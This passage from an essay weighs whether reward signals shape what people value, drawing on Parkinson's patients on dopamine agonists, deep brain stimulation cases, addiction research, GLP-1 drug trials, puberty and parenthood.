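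The learning model suggests how a drug could do this. When a gambler loses, his dopamine should dip, and he learns from the dip to bet less. A drug that keeps the receptors active may hide part of the dip. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that Parkinson's patients learnt better from good outcomes than from bad ones when on dopamine medication, and better from bad outcomes when off it. Suppose a bet wins 40 per cent of the time, and a win at first produces an error of 1 and a loss an error of −1. The average error is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so betting loses its appeal. If the drug halves the effect of losses, the average becomes 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the same losing bet becomes attractive.

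If this account is right, the compulsion should weaken after patients stop the drug, though perhaps slowly. Researchers in the French study followed 30 people with compulsions who had stopped taking agonists, and half were free of the problem after a year (Medical Xpress, *Half of those on Parkinson's drugs may develop impulse control problems*, 2018). This is good evidence that the altered signal was sustaining the desire in many patients. In the others, the learnt estimate may not have faded yet, since a man who stays away from casinos, for example, never has the losses that would correct his estimate of gambling.

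### What patients think of their new desires

If people treat reward as evidence about their values, they should discount desires they know a drug has caused. In *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality*, Tayim, Panicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine Parkinson's patients whose sexual desires had grown markedly since their illness began. All nine blamed their medication, yet six said their new sexuality was consistent with their values.

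One of the nine, a man of 67, described his earlier life with his wife as boringly conventional. On ropinirole, a dopamine agonist, he began visiting nudist beaches and massage parlours. He attributed his behaviour to the drug's chemistry, but said he would rather be hypersexual than have his other symptoms return. A woman reinterpreted her past and felt she should have had more sex. Neither saw the drug as a reason to dismiss the desire.

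Others rejected what was happening to them. A man who spent up to six hours a day in bath houses, sometimes having sex with fourteen or fifteen strangers, called himself a "horrible person" and said he would do anything to gain control. A woman who had grown up believing that masturbation was dirty felt ashamed of doing it up to ten times a day. Both still disapproved of their behavior after years of a strong reward signal favoring it, as the self-endorsed view predicts, but their disapproval did not stop them.

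Acceptance and rejection weren't clearly separate. Six of the nine said they had tried to reduce or stop their behaviour, so at least three had tried to do so even though they considered it consistent with their values. Some did so for a partner's sake. The man who visited the massage parlours had to "fight with" himself before going in, and dreaded meeting a friend outside the nudist club. Perhaps he endorsed the desire but not everything it led him to do.

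These interviews can't show how quickly people come to accept a new desire, because each patient took part only once, between 2 and 22 years after the change. They also don't show how common acceptance is, because only nine of the 33 patients who had reported the problem took part, and people at ease with their sexuality may be more willing to discuss it for several hours.

The drug may also have brought out an existing trait. In *Characteristics of behavioural addiction in Parkinson's disease patients*, 32 patients with compulsions were more likely to say they had sought novelty before their illness than 32 patients without compulsions on an equivalent dose of medication. A lifelong thrill-seeker who starts to gamble may be right to see the gambling as in character. But a man who now loves risk may remember his youth as more daring than it was, much as people who read a purpose into their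 past find one that suits their present behaviour.

A better test would ask patients what they think of the desire before they start the drug, while they take it and a year after they stop. If they approved of the desire only while taking the drug, their approval would seem to depend on reward too. The nine patients provide little evidence on this. According to their clinic notes, only one of the four who had stopped the drug they suspected was no longer hypersexual, and most patients were still taking other dopamine medication.

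### Electrodes in the brain

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a small electric current in certain parts of the brain. This is the simplest form of wireheading, and at least one person has done something similar by accident. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the current could also produce erotic sensations, and came to stimulate herself all day. She neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

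At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. If her values simply followed her rewards, it is hard to explain why she asked. Some of her concern for her ordinary life had survived even though the device's signal competed with it every day. A defender of the reward-grounded view can answer that her family and health still brought their own rewards, and that she asked for help when those outweighed the device's. Her doctors had no measure of these rewards. Still, the case shows that a person can keep pressing the switch without concluding that it is what matters to her.

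Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease most often, and sometimes severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. It changes more than reward, so it gives a less direct test. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes near the nucleus accumbens. He had liked the Rolling Stones and the Beatles without being passionate about music. Some months after stimulation began, he heard a Johnny Cash song on the radio, was deeply moved, and soon listened only to Cash. He was delighted with his new taste, but he went back to his old favourites when the battery ran down.

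This is evidence against the idea that a belief about oneself can sustain a value. The man thought of himself as a Johnny Cash fan, approved of being one, and owned a shelf of his records, yet he apparently loved the music only while the current was on. But this is a single case, and a taste in music is easier to lose than a commitment someone has built a life around.

Patients also disagree about whether stimulation has changed them or restored them. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported interviews with 29 Parkinson's patients before surgery and 18 to 24 months after it. Most moved much better, but 19 said they felt strange or no longer like themselves. Sanneke de Haan and her colleagues interviewed patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt that treatment had made them more themselves. Someone who has been ill since her teens has no healthy adult life to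 compare this with, so when she says she is herself again, she may be describing the person she always wanted to be. If so, she endorsed being that person before the treatment, which only brought her reward signals into line with what she already endorsed.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported in 2004 on a Dutch patient who had to choose in advance between two states. Stimulation let him move but made him manic, and he ran up debts. Without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it on, even though he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital. He accepted that he would have manic wishes so that he could move, but he did not endorse those wishes. He agreed to the hospital because he did not trust them.

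### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge apply the salt result to addiction. If a brain change can make a rat chase a cue for something it has always found disgusting, a similar change could greatly strengthen the pull of cues for drugs that were pleasant from the start. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system oversensitive to drug cues, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. They add that people might even want a drug they know will feel unpleasant.

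Drug craving only partly resembles the rats' craving for salt. The rats wanted salty water before they had ever enjoyed it, but they did enjoy it when they drank it, because their bodies needed salt. An addicted person may keep craving a drug that no longer brings pleasure or meets any need. The rats' craving also weakened when their salt levels recovered, whereas drug cues can trigger craving long after the drug has left the body.

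People respond to such cravings differently, as Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts illustrate. If reward determined what people value, addicts who crave a drug more each year should increasingly approve of it. Many come to hate it instead. The reward-grounded view can explain this hatred by the other rewards that addiction destroys, such as work and friendship, but not easily by the craving itself, which by then is the strongest signal many addicts have.

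Some people recover from a strong addiction quickly. Lee Robins studied American soldiers who returned from Vietnam in 1971, about a fifth of whom had been addicted to heroin or similar drugs there. Of those who had been addicted, only about one in twenty became addicted again during their first year at home. They had left behind the streets, friends and boredom they associated with the drug, and heroin at home was expensive, weaker and shameful. They may have returned to values that addiction had never replaced, or they may have no longer encountered the cues for using the drug. Robins's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the soldiers changed their surroundings and took up their old idea of themselves at the same time.

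### Drugs that weaken cravings

GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, work in the opposite direction. They imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and some patients notice that they also lose interest in alcohol or cigarettes. In a trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder received weekly injections of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and consumed less when the researchers offered them alcohol in a laboratory. They also drank less on the days when they drank, but did not drink on fewer days.

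The participants had not been looking for treatment, so a wish to give up drinking probably doesn't explain the result. This suggests that a drug can weaken a desire without the person first turning against it. But the trial measured craving and drinking, not whether anyone came to think drinking mattered less. A man who leaves his second beer unfinished may still think the pub is the best part of his week, especially if he valued the company all along. Nine weeks is also too short to see whether participants find new ways to spend their evenings and start to describe themselves as people who don't care for drink.

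The effect on drinking is not yet certain either. In an earlier trial by Mette Klausen and colleagues, 127 Danish patients received therapy and either exenatide (an older GLP-1 drug) or a placebo. After 26 weeks, those on exenatide had not reduced their heavy drinking significantly more than those on the placebo, although patients with obesity seemed to benefit.

More is known about what happens to appetite when people stop taking semaglutide. In a large trial of the drug for obesity, participants regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost within a year of their last injection. Most of them presumably still wanted to be lighter, and they had eaten moderately for more than a year on the drug, but their approval of eating less did not keep their appetite down once they stopped taking it. This supports the view that reward drove what they wanted to eat, but it is weak evidence about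 what they valued. Someone whose old craving returns and overcomes their aim of eating less still has that aim if they resent the craving.

### Puberty and parenthood

Puberty also changes reward signals, but people seldom think of the result as interference. Most children find the idea of sex uninteresting or disgusting, and within a few years many of them think about it often. Hormones cause this change, just as ropinirole caused the visits to massage parlours. But puberty takes years, a teenager's classmates go through it too, and parents and books explain it in advance, so she has time and help to fit the new desires into her picture of herself. The change is also permanent, so she won't lose the desire a month later and have to compare life with and without it.

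Some people do reject the desires that puberty brings. A boy in a strict religious family who is attracted to other boys may fight the attraction for years and later come to see it as an important part of who he is. He then endorses a desire that has hardly changed. Reward may have gradually changed his view. But he often changes his mind only after he has met people who live happily as he would like to, or has stopped believing what his church taught, so reasons and company matter too.

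Parenthood changes rewards faster. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid newborn pups or attack them. The hormones of late pregnancy prepare a mother to care for her first litter from birth, much as the injections prepared the salt-hungry rats for the lever. A virgin rat can also come to care for pups without those hormones, but only after living with them for several days. So the same attachment can come from a change in the body's state or from experience.

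In people, the change is less reliable. In 1980 Kay Robson and Ramesh Kumar reported that about 40 per cent of first-time mothers remembered feeling mainly indifferent when they first held their baby. Most felt affection within a week. A mother in that first week may have no warm feeling towards her child and still get up every two hours to feed him, because she believes that he matters and wants to love him. Her commitment comes before the warm feeling, which is some evidence for the self-endorsed view that she already values her son. The evidence would be stronger if the feeling never came, because a week is too short to show whether her commitment could last without it. Even during that week, she has other rewards, such as her family's approval and the relief when the crying stops.

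The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, because the experience may change what they care about in ways they can't foresee. A woman who lives for her work may become someone who would give it up for her daughter, and both before and after the change she would prefer the life she has at the time. If she judges the change by her new values, she is in effect using the new rewards to justify themselves, but if she judges it by her old values, she may have to call her love for her child a distortion, which almost no parent would accept.

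But people who gain new rewards do not always come to approve of the life that brings them. Orna Donath interviewed 23 Israeli mothers who regretted becoming mothers, some of them already grandmothers. Most said that they loved their children but would not have them if they could go back. They did not disown the love that had grown over decades of attachment, but they still did not think motherhood was the life they wanted.
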